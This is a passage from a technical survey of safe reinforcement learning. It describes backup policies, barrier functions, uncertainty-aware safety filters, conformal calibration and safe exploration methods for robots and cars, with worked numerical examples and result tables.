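Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the dynamics changed after the backup policy had been trained. The tasks included a walking humanoid, a two-legged walker and the pole on a cart. On the race car task, the backup policy learned with a model that ignored contact between tyres and road, and the agent then drove in a simulator that included it.

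SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. It earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. The comparison included two standard CMDP algorithms and SAILR, an earlier method that also uses a backup policy. All of them started from the same pre-trained policy, and each experiment ran five times.

In another test, the agent had to swing up the pole using only small greyscale images, three at a time. The ensemble predicted the images' encodings instead of the images. The agent again stayed within its limit and performed almost as well as possible.

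The physical test used a remote-controlled race car that chose an action 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its backup policy came from a simulator. By the end of training, the car earned about twice the backup policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

The backup policy also helped the agent learn the task. In one test, a robot had to find a goal half as wide as the one its pre-trained policy had learned to reach. One agent started from this policy but used a hand-written braking controller as its backup. It was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that learned their task policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even with a safe backup.

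### Where SOOPER's knowledge of danger comes from

SOOPER learns its cost function from recorded costs, but a designer has to define these costs first. On the race car, touching a tyre incurs a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump has a lower cost than a crash. Each step outside the arena incurs a cost of 1. The ensemble learns to predict these costs the same way it learns to predict the car's movement.

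For the five tasks with changed dynamics, the backup policies trained in simulators with randomly varied physics. Training added a penalty wherever the simulators predicted different next states. The policies could learn from safety violations without causing harm because the violations happened in simulation.

Wendl and colleagues also trained backup policies on recorded data alone. For PointGoal1, in which a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazard zones and vases, they used 2 million recorded transitions. SOOPER then improved on the resulting policy while staying within its limit, and did better than the other methods.

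The paper does not state how many of these transitions were violations, but some probably were. Without any violations, the penalty for disagreement might still have kept the policy close to the recorded states, but nothing in the data would have trained it to avoid vases specifically.

A second test on the real race car came closer to learning from safe data. The researchers had the simulator-trained policy drive the car for about ten minutes, then trained a new backup policy on the 25,000 recorded transitions. SOOPER again improved on the backup policy without exceeding the cost limit. However, the policy that collected the data had already learned about collisions in a simulator.

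### SAILR: comparing each action with the backup policy

SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) present in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, does not keep track of a budget. It asks how much riskier the proposed action is than the backup policy's own action. The backup policy takes over if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

where Q estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the backup policy μ acts from the next step on, and η is a small tolerance.

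If the backup policy has a 40% chance of crashing from the current state, a safety critic with a fixed threshold of 0.1 may reject every action. SAILR with η = 0 allows any action whose risk is at most 40%, so the agent can look for a better way to avoid crashing than following the backup policy.

Small increases in risk can add up over an episode. If Q never underestimates the risk, the agent's probability of a violation is at most the initial estimate for the backup policy plus η/(1 − γ), where η is the tolerance. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to this bound, and a tolerance of 0.01 adds 100, which makes it useless.

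In SAILR, when the backup policy takes over, the learning algorithm treats the episode as finished and records a reward of −1. SOOPER's final reward instead depends on the reward the backup policy would have earned from then on. A standard algorithm can learn to avoid interventions in both cases. SAILR's final policy can therefore run without the backup.

However, SAILR's final policy may earn less reward than the best policy. If the best policy would trigger an intervention with discounted probability P, the shortfall can be as large as 2P/(1 − γ), plus any error left by the learning algorithm. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, total reward is at most 100, and a P of 1% allows a loss of 2. If the best policy always triggers an intervention, the bound gives no guarantee.

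Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot that had to circle quickly inside a narrow area and on a running half-cheetah that had to keep one body part within a height range. SAILR had far fewer violations during training than three other methods, including one with a conservative safety critic. On the half-cheetah, the difference was several orders of magnitude.

One version for the half-cheetah used a simple rule that rejected actions based on the predicted height after the next step. The agent had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the backup. They suspect that in some states the rule rejected every action. An agent in such a state cannot avoid the penalty of −1, so it has less reason to correct its behaviour there and may accept the penalty in exchange for rewards earned earlier.

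SAILR assumes the designer knows which states are unsafe. In the main experiments, the cost also rose as the robot approached those states, so the agent received a warning before any violation.

### SaGui: a guide that has already made the mistakes

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train the backup policy before the task is known. This policy, the safe guide (SaGui), is trained in a laboratory or simulator where violations are acceptable. It receives a signal measuring each violation but no task reward. A bonus for covering distance encourages it to move around.

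A second policy, the student, then learns the real task. The student starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first step that incurs a cost. The student also earns a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to choose. The weight of this bonus rises when the student is unsafe and falls as the student becomes safer.

The guide does not need information about the goal. If its observations include everything that affects future costs, and the laboratory's cost limit is no higher than the real one, a policy that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in the real task. This assumes that actions have the same effect on safety in both places.

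Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten repetitions each. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training, and the only other method that did so had an expert that already knew the task. Agents that started with a safe pre-trained policy and continued training it on the new task exceeded the limit. Gradually shifting control from the guide to the student also failed on the two harder tasks.

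Switching after the first cost suits tasks where a few violations are tolerable. In the braking example, the guide would take over when the car hit the wall. SOOPER's rule can intervene earlier because it uses predicted costs.

The results also exclude the guide's own violations in the laboratory, from which it learned what is dangerous. These violations are easier to justify when the same guide helps with many later tasks.

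### Counting the violations that a filter prevents

If a filter works perfectly during training, the agent has no violations to learn from. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Safe Set Guided State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (S-3PO), which uses an "imaginary cost" to measure how much worse the proposed action would have been than the corrected one.

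The filter uses a safety index φ, which rises as a robot gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster. A simulator predicts φ after the proposed action and after the corrected action, and the imaginary cost is the difference. If the proposed action would raise φ to 0.3 and the corrected action would bring it to −0.1, the imaginary cost is 0.4.

This number can be more informative than the size of the correction, which other methods use as a penalty. A slight turn of the steering wheel makes little difference at walking pace but may prevent a crash at high speed. In a test with four hazards, S-3PO's policy incurred costs less often when trained with the imaginary cost than with one based on the size of the correction.

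S-3PO limits the highest imaginary cost in each run, so safe steps cannot make up for one dangerous proposal. If the imaginary cost never rises above zero, the filter never has to intervene, and the robot would behave the same without it.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, including a four-legged one, that had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles or marked areas. In the main tests, the robots had no violations during training. The policy's average cost was also close to zero when they tested it without the filter.

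These results depend on a simulator that predicts the robot's motion exactly. An engineer with such a simulator could also let the agent crash in simulation and learn from the crashes. S-3PO would offer a clearer safety benefit if the robot trained in the real world with the simulator running alongside, but the researchers have not tested this. The filter's guarantee assumes that at most one obstacle is dangerous at a time. The knowledge of danger comes from the designer, who defines the safety index, and from the simulator, which evaluates that index for actions the robot never takes.

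### Circling the edge of the data

All these agents keep learning while they act, so their behaviour can change in ways that nobody has tested. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instead train a policy entirely in advance to explore the edge of the familiar region. Engineers can test this policy before using it, and it stays fixed while it collects data for the next round of training.

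The method needs a function U that gives the uncertainty in each state. The designer chooses a target uncertainty, high enough for the data to be informative but low enough for the agent to recover. Rewarding the agent just for being at this level does not work well, because it goes to one point on the edge and stays there.

Roknilamouki and colleagues therefore reward movement. For each step Δ, the agent earns

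α · (∇U · Δ) + β · (W∇U · Δ)

The gradient ∇U points in the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest. In two dimensions, the matrix W turns this direction by 90°, so it runs along the edge. The weight α is positive below the target level, zero at the target and negative above it, so the agent earns a reward for moving back towards the target from either side. The weight β is 1 at the target and falls with distance from it.

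Suppose uncertainty rises to the east with a gradient of 1, and W turns this gradient to point south. At the target level, a step of 0.1 to the south earns a reward of 0.1, while standing still earns nothing. If U is 0.5 below the target, α is 0.46 and β is 0.54. A step of 0.1 then earns 0.046 to the east or 0.054 to the south, so the agent earns the most by moving diagonally towards the edge.

In a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, the trained policy circled the uncertain regions and rarely entered them. When the researchers added a reward for reaching a goal, it circled the edge and headed for the goal only near the end of the episode. A policy rewarded only for being at the target level stayed in one small area. When the goal reward was added, it went to the goal almost directly and collected little data on the way.

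In more than two dimensions, the edge is a surface, so the agent can follow it in many directions and may keep repeating the same loop. The method also assumes that U never underestimates the simulator's error. In the experiment, the researchers wrote U as a formula, so the agent did not have to estimate its own uncertainty. The exploration reward depends only on where the simulator is unreliable and contains no information about walls or other hazards.

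## Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

An agent that has seen only safe data has no examples of failure, but it can measure how much a new state differs from its data. Many methods treat a large difference as a sign of danger. SOOPER's uncertainty penalty and X-MPSC's rule that every network must agree use this idea, but those agents also have a cost function or a constraint that defines harm. Other methods use unfamiliarity in place of some or all examples of failure.

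### Two kinds of error

Suppose the braking car has practised only on the first 5 m of its road, at up to 3 m/s. It is now at the 2 m mark, moving at 5 m/s. The car has never driven this fast, so a test for unfamiliar states rejects this state. But the state is safe, because the car needs only 6.25 m to stop and has 8 m left.

The next morning, the car is at the 5 m mark at 3 m/s, as it has been many times before. But the road has frozen, and the car brakes at only 0.5 m/s². It needs 9 m to stop but has only 5 m. The test accepts this state because the position and speed are both familiar.

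Treating a safe state as unsafe lowers performance, while treating an unsafe state as safe causes a crash. A stricter threshold prevents more crashes only if the dangerous state looks at least slightly unusual, and the frozen road doesn't. Unfamiliarity indicates danger most reliably when the people who collected the data went nearly everywhere except where it was dangerous. If they left out a corridor because they had no reason to go there, the agent will avoid it too.

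### Barrier functions without unsafe examples

A barrier function B assigns a number to each state x and has three properties:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state in the safe set;
- B(x) < 0 for every other state;
- in every state, some action satisfies dB/dt ≥ −k · B, where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes and k is a positive constant.

(The general definition allows other increasing functions in place of k · B.) At the edge of the safe set, B is zero, so the third condition requires that some action keep B from falling. An agent that always picks such an action never leaves the set.

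For the car with good brakes, B = 10 − x − v²/4 works. With k = 1 and a speed of 4 m/s, the car may coast but not accelerate at the 2 m mark, where B is 4. At the 5 m mark, B is 1 and the car must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. At the 6 m mark, B is 0 and it must brake fully. Like the safety layer, a filter based on B makes the smallest correction that satisfies its condition. But it starts correcting early enough, because B depends on speed.

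Finding B usually requires the system's equations or examples of unsafe states. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn it from camera images of safe demonstrations alone. They create stand-ins for the missing unsafe states:

1. A network learns to imitate the demonstrations, which gives it an estimate of how likely each action is in each state.
2. The algorithm draws random actions in a recorded state and keeps those that the network rates as very unlikely.
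3. A learned dynamics model predicts where each of these actions leads after one step, and the algorithm labels the result unsafe.

A second network then learns B. Training pushes B above zero on recorded states and below zero on the stand-ins, and it enforces the third condition for every recorded state-action pair.

The stand-in unsafe examples reflect the demonstrators' habits. If they always passed a pillar on the left, the first step of a turn to the right becomes an "unsafe" example, even if there is plenty of room. The demonstrations must also contain no state from which a crash is already unavoidable, or B will classify that state as safe. A recording that stops just before a collision would contain such a state, so Castañeda and colleagues collected their driving data by hand.

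They tested the filter on two simulated tasks, with 20 runs each. A robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle, and a car had to follow a corridor with four sharp turns. The controllers being filtered ignored all obstacles. The table gives the share of time spent in collision or outside the room, with the total size of the filter's corrections in brackets.

| Filter | Robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
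| None | 46.7% (0) | 81.0% (0) |
| Barrier function | 0.3% (109) | 1.6% (278) |
| Reject unlikely actions, strictest setting | 2.5% (189) | 8.8% (751) |
| Reject actions on which an ensemble disagrees, best setting | 42.9% (53) | 78.6% (43) |

The last two filters check only one step ahead, and they allow the proposed action if none of 200 random alternatives passes their test. Yet rejecting unlikely actions worked far better than relying on the ensemble, so the ensemble's disagreement was probably a poor predictor of where the walls were. The barrier function did best, but it has no formal guarantee because training enforces its conditions only at sampled points.

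Tabbara (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, trains barrier functions to avoid both unsafe and unfamiliar states. Like CSC, the method borrows from conservative Q-learning. *V-OCBF* (2025) criticises both approaches because the region they mark as safe can be much smaller than the true safe set, especially when the demonstrations don't cover all of that set.

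### Disagreement inside a world model

A world model compresses camera images into encodings, as LS3 does, and predicts the next encoding from the current one and an action. An agent can practise avoiding failures entirely inside such a model, but the model may be wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives into an obstacle that wasn't in the data, and the world model predicts that the car jumps to a safe, familiar place.

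A test of the predicted state alone would therefore find nothing wrong. UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, tests the step that led there. Five or ten networks each predict a bell curve for the next encoding, and the filter computes

u = H(average of the curves) − average of H(each curve)

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a curve is. Subtracting the second term removes the noise that every network expects. Take two networks that each predict one number with a standard deviation of 1. If their curves coincide, u is 0, however noisy the system is. If the centres are 2 apart, u is 0.38, and if they are very far apart, it levels off at 0.69.

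The filter combines this number with a classifier that recognises known failures:

margin = min(m, κ · (ε − u))

Here m is the classifier's output (negative for a failure), ε is the highest acceptable disagreement between the networks, and κ is a scaling constant. The margin becomes negative if the state is a known failure or if the networks disagree by more than ε. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then trains a fallback policy to keep the lowest future margin as high as possible. This policy takes over when the task policy's next action would bring that lowest margin too close to zero.

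### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a threshold with a known error rate. It works as follows:

1. Set aside n cases that played no part in training, and compute the score of each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

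With 99 cases and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If a new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores, even if the model that produced them is poor. But the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and the 5% is an average over many new cases and many calibration sets.

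Steps within a run depend on one another, so Seo and colleagues treat each run as one case. A run's score is the level of disagreement that only a small fraction of its steps exceed. All the calibration runs are familiar, because unfamiliar ones are by definition unavailable. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on familiar runs, but not how often the filter refuses safe new states or accepts dangerous ones that look familiar.

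In one test, a simulated car had to stay within 0.6 m of a centre line. The filter learned from 1,000 safe runs and no failure data. The researchers compared its judgements with the exact safe set, which they computed from the true equations.

| Threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% |
| Set by conformal prediction | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% |

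The calibrated threshold worked well here, though the task suits the method, since every forbidden position is missing from the data.

Seo and colleagues used a harder task to show what failure data add. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They trained one filter on successful runs only and two others on 3,000 runs that included failures, then tested each from 1,000 starting positions.

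| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Unfamiliarity only, from successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Both | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe was about as useful on this task as learning from recorded failures, and combining the two prevented more failures than either alone. A version that also counted random noise as uncertainty had slightly fewer failures (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished. On a real robot playing the block-stacking game Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell less often with the combined filter than with one that covered only the recorded kinds of failure.

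### An ensemble of safety filters

Conformal prediction can also correct a filter's estimates of safety directly. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, trained five filters for a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. The filters differed only in their random starting weights. Each consisted of a safe policy and a network that estimated the smallest safety margin the car would have under that policy.

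The researchers compared these estimates with the margins the policy achieved from 10,000 sampled states. For each filter, they found the overestimate that only 6% of the samples exceeded and subtracted it from every later estimate. A filter accepts the task controller's action if the corrected margin is positive.

The ensemble accepts an action if at least one filter accepts it, the opposite of X-MPSC's rule. If all five reject it, the car follows the safe policy of the filter with the highest corrected margin and chooses again at the next step. The table gives the results of 50 trials.

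| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 | Filter 5 | Ensemble | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 8% | 22% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 46% |
| Correction | 1.61 | 2.37 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.16 | – | – |

The ensemble had two violations and the best single filter had one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ensemble's advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which filters are good and which, like filter 2, are poor. It did not fully protect against a poor filter, though, since an ensemble of only the first two filters had a violation rate of 12%, compared with 8% for filter 1 alone. When the ensemble of five had to stay with one safe policy until the danger passed, its violation rate rose to 6%.

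Filter 2 had the largest correction, which made it the most cautious filter, but it was also the least safe. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that it switched to its safe policy too early. That policy had trained mostly in states close to danger, so it behaved unpredictably when the other cars were still far away.

This also weakens the guarantee. The corrections make the safe policy take over at different times, so the car visits different states from those in the calibration set, and the cases are no longer exchangeable. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which they run the finished system N times from new starting states and count the k runs with a violation. The probability that a future run is safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. For two violations in 50 runs, the mean of this distribution is 94%, with a 5% chance that the true probability is below 88%.

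The second guarantee covers complete runs of the real system, as long as the starting states and the road stay the same. Obtaining it requires test runs in which the system may crash. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) instead adjusts the correction while the system runs. Its filter had fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions, but its guarantee is soft.

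### What a limit on missed hazards costs

Calibration on dangerous cases can limit how often a filter accepts hazardous actions, but it needs labelled failures. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this on a ball that had to roll through a maze without touching the walls or a block that was visible only in the camera images. They calibrated three filters to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions on average.

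| Encoding used by the filter | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

All three met the overall limit, within the error of the test. But the first filter accepted more than 15% of the hazards caused by the block, because its encoding left the block out. When only the block's position changed, the encoding stayed almost the same, and the filter always made the same decision. It made up for these misses by refusing many harmless actions elsewhere. In runs with a planner, the ball reached its goal 39% of the time with the first filter, 32% with the second, and 72% with the third, which matched the rate without a filter.

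### Wrong together

Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, as in the earlier example of the wet road. Suppose five networks learn the car's stopping distance from tests at 2, 3 and 4 m/s, where the car needs 1, 2.25 and 4 m to stop. Beyond their data, many neural networks continue roughly in a straight line, so at 8 m/s the five might predict 11.2, 11.4, 11.6, 11.7 and 11.9 m. These predictions are within 0.7 m of each other, but the true distance is 16 m because it grows with the square of the speed.

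Requiring all five networks to agree doesn't help, because even the most cautious one is 4 m short. A penalty on disagreement stays small for the same reason. In their proof for UPSi, Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that such errors don't occur.

The best measurements of shared error come from other fields. *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) examined 30 networks that predict the behaviour of molecules. The networks had the same training data but different starting weights, and their errors had a correlation of 0.85. If each network's errors average zero and are equally large, 85% of the error variance is common to all of them. The remaining 15% makes the networks differ by only about 39% of their typical error. Training on different samples from the same pool of data didn't reduce the correlation, which was 0.88.

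*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower figure for language models that grade answers. Two graders that differed only in their random seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed helped about a tenth as much as adding an independent grader would. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensemble members still agreed when the data shifted and their errors grew.

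These figures can't be applied to safety filters. The most relevant number would be how often all members accept the same dangerous action. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a similar measure for pairs, the share of comparisons in which two models give the same wrong answer. Tabbara and colleagues report each filter's violation rate, but not how often several filters failed on the same run.

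Ensemble members share fewer errors when they are more varied. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that image classifiers' errors overlap less when their training methods differ more. For molecular models, *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (2021) reduced the shared bias by mixing network designs. In the stopping-distance example, one network built to fit a quadratic curve would expose the error of the other four. But if the road has frozen, every network trained on dry-road data will be wrong, whatever its design.

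### Checking predictions against what happens

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that a world model's ensemble can show little disagreement even when its predictions are wrong. They had models of four simulated tasks predict 50 steps ahead. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, because the predictions had drifted back to familiar encodings. The predicted body positions remained far from the true ones. UNISafe could still react to the early peak in disagreement because it tracks the lowest margin along the way. From familiar starting states, there was no such peak, and disagreement stayed low while the error grew.

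In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a car that crossed a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks disagreed no more inside the patch than outside it, and the filter raised no alarm before the car hit an obstacle. On a second task, in which a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, the filter classified too many states as unfamiliar, so the arm often stalled.

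Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. When recent predictions have been poor, it considers a wider range of encodings around the next prediction and uses the least safe one. On the slippery patch, the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered, and the filter steered away in time. In tests on a real robot arm with delayed camera images, it prevented about twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. The filter has no formal safety guarantee. It can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so the car must still have room to turn at that point.

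## What safe data and unsafe data can each reveal

An agent trained only on safe data can measure how unfamiliar a state is, but unfamiliarity is a poor guide to where danger begins. Whether the agent can find that boundary without violating a safety constraint depends on what it observes at each step and what it knows beforehand.

### Flags and margins on a line

Suppose an agent can move to any position from 0 to 1, and only positions up to 0.7 are safe. The agent knows that positions are safe up to some limit, but not where that limit is. It has visited many positions up to 0.62 without a violation, so the limit could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. More visits to the same stretch would not narrow this range, but a single violation at 0.75 would narrow it to between 0.62 and 0.75.

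The agent can narrow the range further in different ways. If it always tests the middle, each test halves the range, but it commits a violation whenever the middle lies beyond the limit. If it moves forward from 0.62 in steps of 0.01, it makes eight safe moves and then commits one violation, at 0.71. It can't avoid this violation, because only a violation lowers the upper end of the range.

An agent that only has to stay safe doesn't need to know the upper end. It can stay below 0.62 forever, but then it never uses the range from 0.62 to 0.7. So an agent that receives only flags can avoid harm without a violation, though it needs one to locate the limit.

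Suppose the agent now has a sensor that measures its margin, the distance left before the limit. At 0.62, the sensor reads 0.08. The agent also knows that the margin falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, so a move of 0.08 can't take it below zero. The agent can therefore certify every position up to 0.7, the whole safe stretch, without leaving the part it already knew.

The sensor would be useless without the bound, because the margin could be 0.08 at 0.62 and negative at 0.63. An agent that wrongly believes the margin falls by at most 0.5 per unit will certify positions up to 0.78 and commit a violation. Too high a bound slows the agent down. If it allows for a fall of 2 per unit, it certifies positions up to 0.66, takes a new reading there, goes on to 0.68 and then to 0.69, and covers half of the remaining distance each time. If sensor readings can be off by 0.01, the agent has to subtract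 that amount and stops at 0.69.

### Growing a safe region from a seed

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turns this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt. One application is choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. Each pattern x has an unknown value f(x), and SafeOpt searches for the best pattern without trying any whose value is below a threshold h.

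SafeOpt needs a seed, a set with at least one pattern that is known to be safe. From the trials so far, a Gaussian process computes a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the value of each pattern. The algorithm certifies a new pattern x′ if some pattern x that it has already certified satisfies

l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two patterns and L is the fastest rate at which f can change. On the line, f is the margin, h is 0 and L is 1, so a reading of 0.08 certifies everything within 0.08.

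At each round, SafeOpt chooses from two groups of certified patterns, those that could be the best and "expanders", which would certify a new pattern if their value were as high as u(x). It tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds. On the line, this sends the agent towards the edge of the region it knows, where a reading can extend that region, instead of taking more readings at 0.3. In the experiments, a standard algorithm that tried the most promising option made unsafe choices.

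Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a nearly optimal pattern among those it can reach. They also describe which patterns it can't reach. If positions from 0.8 to 0.9 on the line were also safe, an agent that started at 0 would never certify them, even if it could jump there directly, because the bound would have to hold across the unsafe gap. No other algorithm with the same information could do better. The best pattern overall may therefore be unreachable, and whether a better pattern exists outside the reachable set can't be determined without risking a violation.

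The guarantee also depends on numerical settings that someone has to choose. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most methods of this kind for using smoothness in a way that adds a critical setting, and proposes working from the Gaussian process directly. That removes one setting, but the Gaussian process has smoothness assumptions of its own.

### Getting there and back

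A doctor can choose any stimulation pattern next, but a robot has to travel to the place it wants to test. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to this case. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, checks three things before the agent visits a state: that the state satisfies the constraint, that the agent can reach it from the safe region, and that a safe route leads back.

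The test used a simulated Mars rover and real height data for an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm used a stricter limit of 25°. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover started on flat ground without a map, measured heights as it went, and predicted the slopes nearby.

After 525 rounds, SafeMDP had explored over 80% of the area that it could reach safely, without attempting an unsafe slope. Three other versions each left out one part of the method and did worse. A rover that ignored the way back soon got stuck. One that planned return routes but ignored the slope limit drove across the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A third version made both checks but did not look for expanders, and it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

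The theorem requires very wide intervals around each prediction, but in this test Turchetta and colleagues used 1.4 standard deviations on each side. Even if the Gaussian process is correct, the true value falls below the lower bound about 8% of the time. They also had to tune the smoothness of the terrain model to get safe and useful exploration, which is harder on an unmapped planet.

SafeMDP assumes that the designer knows exactly where each action leads. This assumption matters most for systems with momentum. In the braking example, a car at the 7 m mark correctly measures a margin of 3 m, but at 4 m/s it can no longer stop in time. To turn a measured margin into a safe set, the agent needs to know the dynamics, which it can learn from safe data.

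### How many violations flags cost

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study whether an agent that receives only flags for violations ever stops committing them. The agent has no model and makes no assumption about smoothness, so it cannot use a violation in one place to infer whether nearby places are safe. Violations during training are therefore unavoidable.

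In the simplest case, the agent faces a row of machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. The agent tries them in turn and discards a machine as soon as it causes damage. This rule never discards a safe machine, and each unsafe machine causes damage only once. Any rule that identifies all the unsafe machines must let each one cause damage at least once, because a machine that has not yet caused damage looks just like a safe one.

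Castellano and colleagues count exposure, which is the number of times the agent uses an unsafe machine, whether or not damage follows. They prove that average exposure is at most

Σ 1/μₐ

where μₐ is the probability that unsafe machine a causes damage in one use, and the sum runs over all the unsafe machines. A machine that fails once in 10 uses takes 10 uses to expose, on average. One that fails once in 1,000 uses takes 1,000, and it has a 90% chance of getting through the first 100 without damage. A long safe record is therefore weak evidence about rare failures.

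If the designer tolerates some damage, a single failure no longer proves that a machine is unsafe. The agent instead runs a statistical test on each machine, and it must use unsafe machines more often to tell similar failure rates apart. Suppose a machine may fail in up to 10% of uses, and the agent should wrongly discard at most 5% of the clearly good ones. If "clearly good" means a failure rate of 5% or less, the bound allows an average of 146 uses of each unsafe machine. If it means 1% or less, the bound falls to 22, but the agent may discard many acceptable machines with failure rates between 1% and 10%.

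For systems with many states, the agent learns a function B(s, a), which is 0 if some policy is certain to avoid damage after action a in state s, and −∞ if none is. B starts at 0 everywhere. When an action causes damage, its value drops to −∞, and the drop spreads backwards to any action that can lead to a state with no safe actions left. The update assumes the best possible next action, so it never marks a state unsafe just because a reckless policy crashed from there. SQRL's critic can wrongly mark such a state unsafe because its estimates depend on the policy that acts next.

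The average number of steps until the agent has found every unsafe action is at most

(T + 1) · N/ρ · log(N + 1)

Here N is the number of pairs of states and actions, ρ is the lowest probability of any transition that can happen, and T is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the damage. For N = 1,000, ρ = 0.1 and a delay of 4 steps, the bound is about 345,000 steps. A delay of 9 steps doubles it. Castellano and colleagues describe this upper limit as loose. It shows that exposure is finite, but not how many violations an agent must see. The required data grow more slowly than in comparable bounds for finding the best policy, because the agent needs to know only whether damage is possible, not how much reward each action earns.

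The proof assumes the agent can try any action in any state, which usually requires a simulator. In the paper's experiment, a simulated robot first learned to avoid the walls of a small room and an obstacle in the middle, during 2 million episodes that started in random places. It then learned to reach a goal, and succeeded in all 100 test runs at each stage of this training. An ordinary agent reached the goal in only about half of its test runs after 50,000 episodes, but it had no preparatory training.

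Structure can greatly reduce the number of violations needed to learn what is unsafe. If the line is divided into 100 positions, 30 of them unsafe, an agent that treats each position separately needs 30 violations to identify them all. If the agent can use the fact that a single limit separates the safe positions from the unsafe ones, it needs only one.

### What an expert avoids

The learner may not need to see any violations if it can watch an expert who already knows the constraint. Suppose the expert gets more reward the further it goes along the line, but always stops at 0.7. The learner can infer that something forbids going further. This inference works only if the learner knows what the expert wants, because an expert whose destination was 0.62 would stop there even if the limit were further along.

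*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) applies this idea to routes. It assumes that the expert takes the lowest-cost route that satisfies every constraint, and that the learner knows each route's cost and how the system moves. Any lower-cost route that the system could have taken must then break the unknown constraint. The algorithm samples these untravelled routes and treats them as unsafe trajectories.

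It then divides the space into cells and looks for a set of forbidden cells that fits all the evidence. Each cell gets the value 1 if it is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The values must add up to 0 along each demonstration and to at least 1 along each route that does better than the expert's on the task's objective. As with any unsafe trajectory, the learner doesn't know which cell makes such a route unsafe. To find out, the algorithm varies only a small part of a demonstration. If a better route differs from the expert's in a single cell, that cell must be forbidden.

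In a small example, an expert moves around a U-shaped obstacle on a 5-by-5 grid. Before the first demonstration, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) sets of forbidden cells are possible. The table shows how many remain.

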